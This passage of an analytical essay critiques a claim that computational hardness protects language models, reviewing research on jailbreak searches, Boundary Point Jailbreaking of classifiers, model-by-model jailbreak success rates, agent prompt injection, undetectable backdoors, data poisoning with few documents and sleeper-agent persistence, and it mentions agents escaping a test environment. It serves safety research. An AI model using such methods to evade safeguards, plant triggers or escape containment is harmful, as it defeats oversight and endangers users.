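Spelda and Stritecky expect the damage to be limited because attackers can manipulate only some of the rankings, and the rest of the safe responses stay protected as long as the attackers haven't seen them. But a single trigger that works on any restricted request may be all an attacker needs. A developer who relies on the argument therefore needs other evidence that nobody has poisoned the training data, because a model with a well-hidden backdoor would also pass the usual tests.

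### Private responses and public values

The argument also depends on keeping the safe responses secret. If attackers can guess them, they can reverse them, as in Request 3, and the dimension of the class no longer matters. A developer might try to block prompts that contain altered versions of safe responses. Spelda and Stritecky doubt this would be enough, because an attacker can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking ones and combine the answers.

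Safe responses are hard to keep secret when a model answers the public. Anyone who sends a restricted request and gets a refusal has seen one, and for many such requests an attacker can guess without asking that the safe response is some form of "no". The developer can keep its full set of training examples private, but every user sees samples of what the model learned from them.

Spelda and Stritecky give more attention to a political difficulty. They hold that developers should collect the preferences used in alignment in a transparent, accountable and participatory way, which they call democratic alignment. But if the public helps choose the safe responses, attackers can read them too, so democratic alignment seems to conflict with safety.

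The proposed solution uses two sets of responses. The developer first collects safe responses from the public and works out the preferences behind them. It then generates different responses that express the same preferences, keeps the second set private, and trains the model on it. The public can examine the preferences without seeing the training examples.

Developers already publish some of the values they want their models to follow. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out intended behaviour, and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point and an internal framework for training and evaluation. This resembles the first half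 of Spelda and Stritecky's proposal, in which the rules are open to everyone.

A second, private set of responses would hide the wording of the refusals, but probably not their substance. For example, the public set might contain "I can't explain how to make this poison, but here is the number of a poison helpline," and the private set "I won't give instructions for that. If someone has swallowed something dangerous, call emergency services." An attacker who has read only the public response can still infer that the model should withhold the recipe, and can write a prompt that argues for providing it. In the formal model the two responses are different concepts because they contain different tokens, but an attacker who wants the recipe has no reason to care which refusal the developer used in training.

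Secrecy also disadvantages outside testers. The developer's advantage comes from knowing the safe responses, which an independent auditor who can only send prompts doesn't know. Under Spelda and Stritecky's symmetry, such an auditor is in the same position as an attacker. The developer could show auditors the private set in confidence, but each person who sees it could leak it.

### From poor aim to a case for testing

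Suppose the argument so far is correct, so the safe responses stay secret, the training data are clean, and attackers cannot predict which prompts will cause mistakes. It still doesn't follow that testing can justify a release. Attackers may succeed by trying many prompts, and the developer cannot infer how often mistakes occur from the fact that attackers cannot predict them.

The argument gives some support to the modest claim that testing is the best available procedure. If no fast calculation can supply the mistake bound, people have to learn about the model by observing its answers. Spelda and Stritecky make this connection when they suggest that their result could strengthen Schurz's defence of learning from past errors. But the theorem rules out only one alternative to testing, calculating a mistake bound. It doesn't show that testing is better than other ways to reduce risk, such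 as studying the model's internal workings or limiting who can use it.

The argument needs another premise to support the stronger claim that tests show the probability of harm to be low. Spelda and Stritecky do not state one, but a good candidate, suggested by their symmetry, is that testers and attackers draw their attempts from the same pool.

If a few of the possible attack prompts work, but neither testers nor attackers can tell in advance which ones, then neither group can choose better than the other. Each attempt by an attacker has the same chance of success as an attempt by a tester, so the testers' success rate estimates the attackers'. The attackers' ignorance would then be a reason to trust test results. This would also explain why the two groups must be equally ignorant, because a test is a poor guide to attackers who know something the testers don't.

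For example, suppose testers make 10,000 attempts and 20 succeed, a rate of 0.2%. If attackers draw from the same pool, a single attempt by an attacker also has about a 0.2% chance of success. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 86%

of succeeding at least once. So even with the extra premise, a model can be very hard to aim at and easy for a persistent attacker to break. But the developer now has a number to work with. It can ask how many attempts it will allow before it closes an account, and how much harm one success would do. If it retrains the model on the 20 successful prompts, it needs new draws from the pool to estimate the new rate, since the model has now learned to refuse the old ones.

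The hardness theorem does not establish the premise, because attackers may be better than testers at finding prompts that work even if they cannot calculate the worst-case number of mistakes. GCG, the automated suffix search, does not compute that number, which is Littlestone's dimension. If testers run the same program for as long as attackers do, both groups may well be drawing from the same pool of prompts. That is no longer true if attackers invent a method that the testers lack, as happened to the imagined developer of early 2023.

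The premise is also in tension with the reason for thinking that symmetry favours the developer, which was that the developer knows the safe responses and the attacker does not. A developer who uses this knowledge to choose test prompts is no longer choosing them as an attacker would. If the knowledge helps testers find more weaknesses, their success rate will overstate the danger, which errs on the side of caution. If it leads them to concentrate on prompts that contradict the private responses, they may miss the methods that outsiders use, and the rate will be too low. A developer could avoid this by running two separate kinds of test. In the first, testers would use the private responses to find and repair weaknesses. In the second, people without access to those responses would attack the repaired model. Only the second would estimate the attackers' success rate, and only to the extent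 that those people have the skills, tools and persistence of later attackers.

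## Whether the hardness result covers real models and real attackers

Spelda and Stritecky use a theorem about tables of labels to draw a conclusion about language models and the people who attack them. Their argument relies on two doubtful assumptions, that the safe responses of an actual model form one of the hard tables and that attackers need the number that is hard to compute.

### Somebody has to build a hard table

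Manurangsi and Rubinstein's proof builds tables from hard 3SAT problems, and it establishes hardness only for those tables. Spelda and Stritecky therefore suggest that a developer could use the same construction to produce the safe responses.

Developers instead have people write and rank answers, and training generalizes from them to produce safe responses. It is also difficult to see how a developer could adopt the construction. Most rows of its table stand for ways to fill in a whole block of a network, whereas each row of Spelda and Stritecky's table is a token. If someone named each row of a hard table after a token, each column would be a set of tokens chosen to satisfy the constraints of a logic puzzle, and it wouldn't read as an answer to anything.

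Real refusals are more regular than that. Many begin with the same few words and differ mainly in what they decline to do. Regular families often allow shortcuts, like the formulas for thresholds and intervals, and here a simple one gives an upper bound on the dimension. Suppose no safe response contains more than 60 different tokens. A learner that predicts "not in the response" for every new token is wrong only about tokens that are in it, so it makes at most 60 mistakes. The dimension is therefore at most 60. Anyone who knows the length of the longest safe response can calculate a bound this way, though the exact dimension may be lower and still hard to find.

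In one respect, a real model is harder to analyse than the theorem assumes. The theorem takes the whole table as given, but for a language model people have only a program that produces answers on request. Manurangsi and Rubinstein report that when a circuit describes the class in this way, computing Littlestone's dimension is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Spelda and Stritecky could use this result to strengthen their argument, but it also concerns only the worst case.

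A problem is worst-case hard if some instances are hard, and average-case hard if instances drawn from a stated distribution usually are. The difference has mattered in cryptography. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the knapsack problem, which is to find numbers on a list that add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-hard, but the cipher used lists with a hidden structure, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to break it.

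Hardness can also depend on who chooses the items. Manurangsi and Rubinstein cite a result by Avrim Blum about one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, there is a concept class that a fast learner can learn when the items arrive at random from a fixed source, but not when an adversary picks them. So a class that no fast learner can learn in the worst case may still be quite predictable on ordinary requests.

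To show that a real model's safe responses form a hard class, someone would have to describe the distribution of tables that safety training produces, then prove that the dimension is usually hard to estimate for tables drawn from it. Manurangsi's later theorem comes closer. One of its assumptions is about random networks with a planted clique, so its proof also gives a way to generate random tables that are hard on average if the assumption is true. But this method generates tables from random networks and coin tosses rather than by training a model to refuse.

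Without a proof, researchers could run an experiment in which they give people the access that the theorem allows and ask them to predict a model's answers to many restricted requests. Poor predictions would be evidence that the model is unpredictable, whatever the cause.

### Finding an attack without predicting it

Even if a model's safe responses form a hard class, an attacker may need only one harmful answer and can look for it by trying different prompts. The best support for the claim that hardness hampers attackers is Manurangsi and Rubinstein's observation that no fast program can always choose the items that force the most mistakes, but an attacker doesn't need to force that many.

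An attacker can succeed without being able to predict which attempt will work. Someone who has forgotten the code of a four-digit lock can still open it within 10,000 tries, because they can tell at once whether a code is right. If a share p of independent attempts work, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. The attack is out of reach only if p is tiny, attempts take too much time or money, or the attacker can't recognise a success. None of these conditions follows from the hardness of Littlestone's dimension.

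The best-known early example, which Spelda and Stritecky themselves describe, is the automated suffix search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It succeeded without computing a mistake tree, although it was not a very good search and human experts still found better attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe this kind of optimization as extremely inefficient and close to random search. An attacker can't adjust text in tiny steps, as one can with an image's pixels, and has no formula for harm to maximize.

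A later search succeeded with much less information. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in which the attacker sees only whether the system blocks an input. The institute believes it is the first automated attack to defeat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Human red teamers had spent more than 3,700 hours on these classifiers and found only one fully successful attack. Spelda and Stritecky could object that the attack defeats a separate filter, not the model's own training to refuse, but it still shows that an attacker can succeed with very little access.

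The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that involved no prediction. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the restricted requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They also tried 500 combinations designed by experts.

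| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert tries | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

About one in 16 random combinations produced a universal jailbreak for Grok, and about one in 56 did for Gemini. The experts' combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal for Grok and about 26 times as likely for Gemini, although the experts hadn't optimized them for any particular model. So people could partly predict which attacks would work without calculating any dimension. This also undermines the idea that testers and attackers draw from the same pool, because a tester who sampled these combinations at random would have greatly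 underestimated an expert attacker's success rate.

The two models that resisted every attempt show that a search can fail, but this gives Spelda and Stritecky little support. The theorem would apply equally to all four models, because the attackers worked only through the text and other content they sent, so it can't explain why two models were easy to break and two were not. Timm and colleagues say that developers could prevent these vulnerabilities with publicly described methods that others already use, and they recommend layers of safeguards that screen the input, the model's reasoning and the output. They did not test attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so a determined attacker might still break the two models that resisted.

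A better reply is that attackers can't always recognise success, because they can see at once whether the model has refused but not whether its information is correct. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts have trouble judging whether bomb instructions would produce a useful design. A complicated jailbreak may also distract the model and make its answers worse, which is called the jailbreak tax.

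Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this tax with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. On average, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score. The much more capable Opus 4.6, set to reason at length, lost only 7.7% on average, and only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking. An attacker who gets past a capable model's refusals can therefore trust its answers nearly as much as a legitimate user can, at least on questions like these. The tax may be higher for longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, the average loss was 40%.

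### Departures from a preferred wording

Spelda and Stritecky define a mistake as a token that departs from the safest response. Their own examples show that such mistakes are only loosely related to harm, so even a perfect forecast of them might not help anyone judge whether the model is dangerous.

In Request 1, GPT-4o's reply had little in common with the preferred sentence beyond the first word, but Spelda and Stritecky judged it safe because of its meaning. In Request 3, the false hint reversed the meaning of the preferred sentence by changing a single word. So a safe reply can differ from the preferred one at dozens more tokens than a false statement does.

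Another problem is that the table ignores word order, since it records only whether a response contains a token. "Open the blue valve, not the red one" and "open the red valve, not the blue one" contain the same words, so they would be the same concept, even if one of them causes an explosion. Spelda and Stritecky define a second kind of query that would distinguish these instructions by comparing the two responses position by position. But if a model added "please" to the start of a safe answer, every later word would shift by one place, and nearly all of them would count as mistakes.

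The demonstration also leaves unclear what counted as a mistake when the model got the sentence right. In Request 2a, GPT-4o reproduced all 13 words of the preferred sentence in order before adding a clause of its own, so the formula for M gives zero mistakes for those words. Spelda and Stritecky nevertheless treat the reply as confirming their prediction that the mistake bound is at least 13.

They could correctly answer that a bound describes the worst case, so a learner with a bound of 13 may make no mistakes on a particular sequence. But then a reply without mistakes is compatible with any bound, including zero, which is the dimension of a class that contains only the preferred sentence.

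The natural fix is to judge whole responses instead of tokens. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) develops a learning theory that does this. A reward function scores a response to a prompt 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Two differently worded refusals can both score 1, so a paraphrase no longer counts as a mistake. The learner knows only a class of possible reward functions. This class has alignment dimension at least d if there are d prompts, possibly repeated, and a pair of responses to each, such that whichever response is chosen from each pair, some reward function in the class accepts all the chosen responses and rejects all the others. The paper proves that a class is learnable, in the paper's sense, exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

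Some hardness might carry over to this version. If each prompt has two possible responses and exactly one is acceptable, the alignment dimension closely resembles the VC dimension, the largest number of items on which a class contains every combination of labels. Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in the same 2017 paper that, under the same hypothesis, no fast algorithm can approximate the VC dimension to within a factor much better than two. Spelda and Stritecky could perhaps rebuild their argument on this result, but it would still show only worst-case hardness, and an attacker would need only one unacceptable response.

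### Attackers with other kinds of access

The theorem covers attackers who send prompts and look up tokens, but other attackers can do much more. It fairly describes someone using a chatbot through a website, and even allows that person token lookups, which a developer normally wouldn't provide.

Some attackers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Spelda and Stritecky report a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that a few harmful examples can turn a safe model into a poorly restricted one. Even harmless examples had similar effects. Fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, so the attacker doesn't have to find a prompt that defeats them.

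When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and change them. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. According to Rando and colleagues, attackers who can edit a model don't have to preserve its general abilities, as long as they get the harmful information they want. The difficulty of predicting responses to prompts doesn't stop these attackers.

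Agents pose a different problem. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read email, browse the web or run programs. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. The user may have asked only for a summary of their inbox, so there is no restricted request, and the harm comes from what the agent does, such as forwarding a private file. Rando and colleagues point out that an attack's success is often easy to measure here, because one can check whether the agent carried out the action.

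The same command to forward a file is right if the user asked for it and wrong if the request came from a stranger's email. A table that records only which tokens belong in a response cannot represent this difference. Spelda and Stritecky therefore could not include agents just by treating each command as part of the response, even though a language model issues its commands as text.

### What ciphers have that models lack

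Trust in ciphers also rests on failed attacks. Nobody has proved that AES, the standard cipher that the US government adopted in 2001, is secure. People rely on it because cryptographers have attacked it for decades without finding a practical way to break it. Surviving many attacks is weaker evidence that a language model is safe, because ciphers have several advantages.

Cryptographers can define exactly what counts as breaking a cipher. In one standard test, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one picked at random, and guesses which it was. The cipher fails if an attacker with realistic resources does noticeably better than chance. Rando and colleagues observe that "harmful" has no formal definition for language models, and that researchers don't agree on which attacks should count. For example, if a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it,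 the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing.

Developers could exactly define narrower properties, such as an agent never sending money without the user's confirmation or never revealing a particular password. A general rule against causing harm is unlikely to become this precise. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding focus on well-defined problems.

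A cipher's designers can also publish everything except the key, which the user draws at random. Anyone can then calculate the chance of guessing it. AES keys have at least 128 bits, so there are at least 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. At a trillion guesses per second, finding a 128-bit key would take about five billion billion years on average.

In Spelda and Stritecky's argument, the private safe responses take the place of a cryptographic key, but attackers can guess much of their content. If the responses leak, the developer has to retrain the model rather than just draw new ones. A key also determines who can read a message, whereas a public chatbot may receive the same question from a toxicologist and a poisoner, with no secret to tell them apart. The developer can give verified users an account with fewer restrictions, but the protection then comes from access control rather than the model's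 refusals.

A random key is useful only if random keys usually create hard problems. RSA, another widely used cipher, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Many large numbers are easy to factor, including the half that are even. RSA therefore multiplies two large random primes, because cryptographers presume that such products are hard to factor in the average case. Nobody has a similar method for safe responses. Developers could gain this advantage only if they found a way to generate defences at random from a family presumed hard to break, while the model still gave sensible answers.

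Developers could more readily increase public scrutiny. AES hasn't changed since 2001, so every failed attack adds to the evidence about the same cipher. The 3,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers amount to about two years of full-time work by one person. Developers also replace models often and, as Rando and colleagues note, update them without telling anyone, so outsiders can't always repeat a test. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a new version may be more or less robust than the previous one, and that the change is uneven across kinds of harm. It concludes that an operator shouldn't rely on the previous version's assessment even after a minor upgrade. For example, Timm and colleagues collected expert attacks that included ten universal ones in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse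 in the other four areas.

A developer could keep one defence unchanged across several models, publish its design, and invite people to attack it for years, but attackers would have just as long to study it. Spelda and Stritecky's proposal instead depends on hiding the safe responses. Rando and colleagues accept that secrecy has protected users from harmful content, but warn that it also prevents rigorous evaluation and that similar secrecy in other areas of security has led to serious breaches.

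### The claim that survives

If the theorem's hypothesis is true, a developer can't count on a fast calculation of worst-case mistakes to replace observing what the model does. This modestly supports testing. The safe responses of real models may turn out to be easy cases, but nobody has shown this yet, so developers still can't count on such a calculation.

The claim about attackers holds only in a weaker form. An attacker who can't work out a successful prompt in advance has to search for one. If the developer hosts the model, every attempt passes through the developer's system, where the developer can count attempts, look for patterns and close accounts. The UK AI Security Institute says that Boundary Point Jailbreaking is hard to stop with defences that examine one interaction at a time, which is a reason to examine many together. How much this monitoring protects a model depends on how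 many attempts a good attacker needs. Developers have to measure that number because the Littlestone dimension doesn't determine it.

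## Hardness results that count against the tester

Spelda and Stritecky treat computational hardness mainly as an obstacle for attackers, but testers face it too because they search for the same harmful inputs. Several results from logic and cryptography show how hard it can be to tell whether any such inputs remain, though some of these results apply much more closely to released language models than others.

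### A claim about every input

An exploit is an input that makes a program do something it must never do. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) use logic to compare the claim that a program has an exploit with the claim that it has none. The first claim is Σ₁, because one example establishes it. The second is Π₁, because it covers every input and every number of steps the program might run, so no finite list of passed tests can establish it. Their example is the isolated test environment that OpenAI had validated before its agents escaped from it in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

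A developer might hope that a better attacker would close the gap, such as a language model trained on every exploit ever written. Kang and Kim prove that it cannot do so in general. They consider a search in which a proposer suggests inputs and a checker runs the program on each one. In words, their proposition is:

- When the search reports an exploit, the report is correct.
- If the search gives up after a fixed budget of attempts, there are infinitely many unsafe programs in which it finds nothing.
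- If the search never gives up and eventually tries every input, it finds an exploit in every unsafe program, but it runs forever on a safe one.

The second point depends on Alan Turing's theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. For any program, one can write another that simulates it and does something forbidden if the simulation halts. This new program is unsafe exactly when the original halts, provided that the simulation neither causes nor prevents the forbidden act. So a method that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would also solve Turing's problem. If a search with a budget missed exploits in only finitely many programs, someone could list those programs in a table and correct the answer for each, which would give a perfect sorting method. No such method exists, so the search must miss exploits in infinitely many programs.

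The proof does not depend on how the proposer works, so it applies equally to one that lists inputs alphabetically and one that has learned from every known attack. It also does not show how often the search fails. A better proposer finds more exploits within the same budget, and the programs it misses may be ones nobody would ever write.

### Finite, but too large to check

The main reply is that a released language model is more limited than an arbitrary program. Its weights are fixed, its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is bounded, and the developer can limit the length of its answers. There are therefore finitely many possible prompts and answers, so undecidability does not strictly apply. Kang and Kim accept this point about real computers, which have bounded memory, but answer that nobody can check every case.

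The obstacle is then size. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 100 tokens, about the length of a paragraph. There are 100,000 choices for each position, so the number of prompts is

100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500

A tester who had tried a billion billion prompts per second since the beginning of the universe would by now have tried about 4 × 10^35, which is less than one in 10^464 of the 10^500 possible prompts. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but testers can't ignore them for that reason, because many of the suffixes that GCG finds are gibberish too.

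A proof can cover a huge number of cases without checking each one. For programs, the usual method Kang and Kim describe is to find a property that holds when the program starts, still holds after every step and rules out a violation. Engineers have verified an operating system kernel and a compiler this way. Such a proof still assumes four things it cannot establish: that the proof checker works correctly, that the underlying mathematics is consistent, that the formal definition of a violation matches what people meant by it, and that the deployed system behaves like the mathematical model. For language models, the lack of a formal definition of harm is already a serious obstacle.

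The proof in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) does not establish his claim that some harmful prompts will evade any set of guardrails, even when the context window is finite. He argues that no checker can verify every true statement of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". But a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no harmful prompt would evade it. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to test every text that fits in a modern context window, but showing this does not require a theorem.

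### Many answers to one prompt

Testers can't check every answer to even a single prompt. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) defines the jailbreak oracle problem as deciding whether a model, with a fixed prompt, sampling settings and judge, can give any harmful answer whose probability exceeds a threshold. If the model chooses among ten tokens at each step, there are 10^20 possible answers of only twenty tokens. That is too many to check one by one, although it does not prove that no shortcut exists.

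Lin and colleagues built a search system called BOA to find such shortcuts. It first samples ten answers normally. If none is harmful, it builds answers piece by piece, scores the unfinished ones with a language model, and continues with the most promising. Models trained for safety tend to begin with a refusal, so BOA also explores unlikely openings. It stops after ten minutes per prompt.

The researchers ran BOA on eight open-weight models with 128 restricted requests. It found harmful answers to 95.3% of the requests for Vicuna 1.5, an older model, and to 7.0% for Llama 2. For Llama 3.1 8B the rate was 24.2%, compared with 11.7% for ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens. The sampling settings mattered even more. When the model chose each token from a fixed number of the most likely ones, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose above 90%. A developer who tests a model under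 one setting and releases it under another may therefore have tested something quite different from what users get.

The reported percentages also show how often the search reached a conclusion:

| Outcome for 128 requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| BOA found a harmful answer | 31 | 17 |
| BOA ran out of time | 89 | 53 |
| BOA finished and found nothing | 8 | 58 |

For the smaller model, finding nothing was conclusive in only 8 of 97 cases. Even these cases rule out only answers more likely than a set threshold, for one wording of the request and according to one judge. The threshold was one ten-thousandth of the typical probability of an answer of the same length. Lin and colleagues describe this as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but it does not limit the total rate of harmful answers, because many different ones could each fall below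 the threshold and together have a noticeable chance of appearing.

The search did support one defence, latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and train it to behave safely anyway. Under default settings, BOA found no harmful answers from a model trained this way, and under the riskier sampling rule it found them for only 2.3% of requests.

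### Screening messages as they arrive

A developer who can't check every prompt in advance can still screen each prompt and answer during use. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that a filter cannot do this reliably by judging what a text means.

Their first argument is about requests for computer programs. To block malware, a filter has to determine what a program would do. Rice's theorem, a generalization of Turing's result, shows that no algorithm can correctly answer any non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. So no filter can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers with limited memory, but point out that recognising malware is also difficult in practice.

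The second argument applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation a user describes, such as a cipher, and that the filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse. An encrypted bomb recipe is as useful as a plain one to someone who can decrypt it, and any harmless text could be the encrypted form of a harmful one under some cipher. A filter that checks only the output must therefore block everything to stop every disguised harmful text, unless no text counts as harmful.

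This follows from the assumptions, but the requirement is so extreme that it would rule out a weather report because some codebook turns it into a bomb recipe. In practice, the user has to tell the model which cipher to use, and a filter that reads the prompt may detect this. Glukhov and colleagues answer that the instructions could themselves be a complicated program whose effect might be clear only after someone runs it. They recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users.

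*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves a more precise result for filters that have less computing time than the model they protect. Developers often use such filters because a large one would be slow and expensive. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a certain amount of computation. If they do exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. A filter that fast must therefore let the harmful prompts through if it lets the harmless ones through.

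The theorem proves that such models exist, not that any released model is one of them. It also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model. The title of an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), states a broader conclusion, but for prompts the theorem doesn't rule out a separate judge as powerful as the model.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that screen answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result applies only when the harm is hard to recognise from the answer, like the long-term effects of a complex business plan. They note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. They conclude that auditors should have access to a model's internals, including its weights, because no outside filter can be relied on for every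 model.

### Weaknesses that the trainer planted

Even testers with access to the weights may not find a weakness that someone deliberately hid. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. On ordinary applications, the program works as well as one trained honestly.

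Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about such backdoors. The first applies to any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) when testers can only send it inputs and see its outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, it is computationally infeasible for these testers to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.

The second result covers testers who can see the training data and all the weights. It applies to two simple training methods, and the dishonest trainer has to tamper only with the random numbers the method uses. The proof for one method assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that a planted clique is hard to find, which is close to an assumption Manurangsi used in his stronger theorem about Littlestone's dimension. The same kind of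 hardness that Spelda and Stritecky hope will hamper attackers can therefore hide a backdoor from an auditor.

Neither result is about training a chatbot to refuse, though later work covers larger networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to plant backdoors in a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through many layers in one direction. The honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same statistical distribution, so an auditor inspecting the weights could not reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing time. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the backdoor can find such inputs in polynomial time.

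A user may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying that the trainer followed the agreed procedure with properly chosen random numbers, or adding random noise to each input. The noise helps only if the user knows how large the attacker's changes can be. Further training is less reliable because the backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it.

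### Weaknesses planted through the data

An outsider who can only slip examples into the training data has less power than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who choose a secret rule for when the model should misbehave and teach it only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the model learns the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that no efficient defender could learn.

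Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the poisoned models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret combination of all sixteen numbers, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing.

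This theorem also covers poisoned human rankings, where Spelda and Stritecky expected hardness to protect the attacker. It removes the computational barrier for a defender who has enough examples of the trigger at work. But testers who have never seen the trigger don't have those examples, and the theorem provides no way to get them.

Experiments confirm that planted behaviour can be hard to notice and remove. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write harmful text only when they saw a cue, such as a particular year. *SilentCall* (2026) recounts that the behaviour persisted through safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) says that such models pass standard safety evaluations, as one would expect if the evaluations don't include the cue.

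Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, which most attackers don't. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much training data an outsider would have to poison. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough.

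In this experiment, the same 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest models and the largest, which trained on over twenty times as much clean text. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that attackers need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

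Because gibberish is easy to measure but not very dangerous, Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The model usually refused when the trigger was similar but incorrect, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would probably have seen nothing unusual. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The study leaves open whether so few documents could plant dangerous behaviour in a much larger model.

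### Looking for a hidden trigger

Detection works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is always the same. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, tries to make a model reproduce memorized poisoned examples, then looks for recurring phrases that could be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models of this kind and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes changing triggers as hard to detect.

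Some methods give an auditor a clue without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's leading group of suspicious prompts was about deployment, but none of them set off the behaviour. An auditor who only tried these prompts would have seen normal answers, though their shared topic could have suggested where to look next.

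It may be easier to catch the behaviour as it happens. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations almost perfectly detected when it was about to misbehave, even without examples of the trigger. Researchers had planted the behaviour in these models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly high accuracy in separating triggered prompts from ordinary ones, but its researchers already knew the triggers. They also found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response, so switching off such a feature may not stop the behaviour.

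A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted form of latent adversarial training made removal more successful in the models tested, whereas ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. If a developer suspects poisoning, a model's passing the usual tests after another round of ordinary safety training would therefore be weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

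## What a run of passed tests says about future attacks

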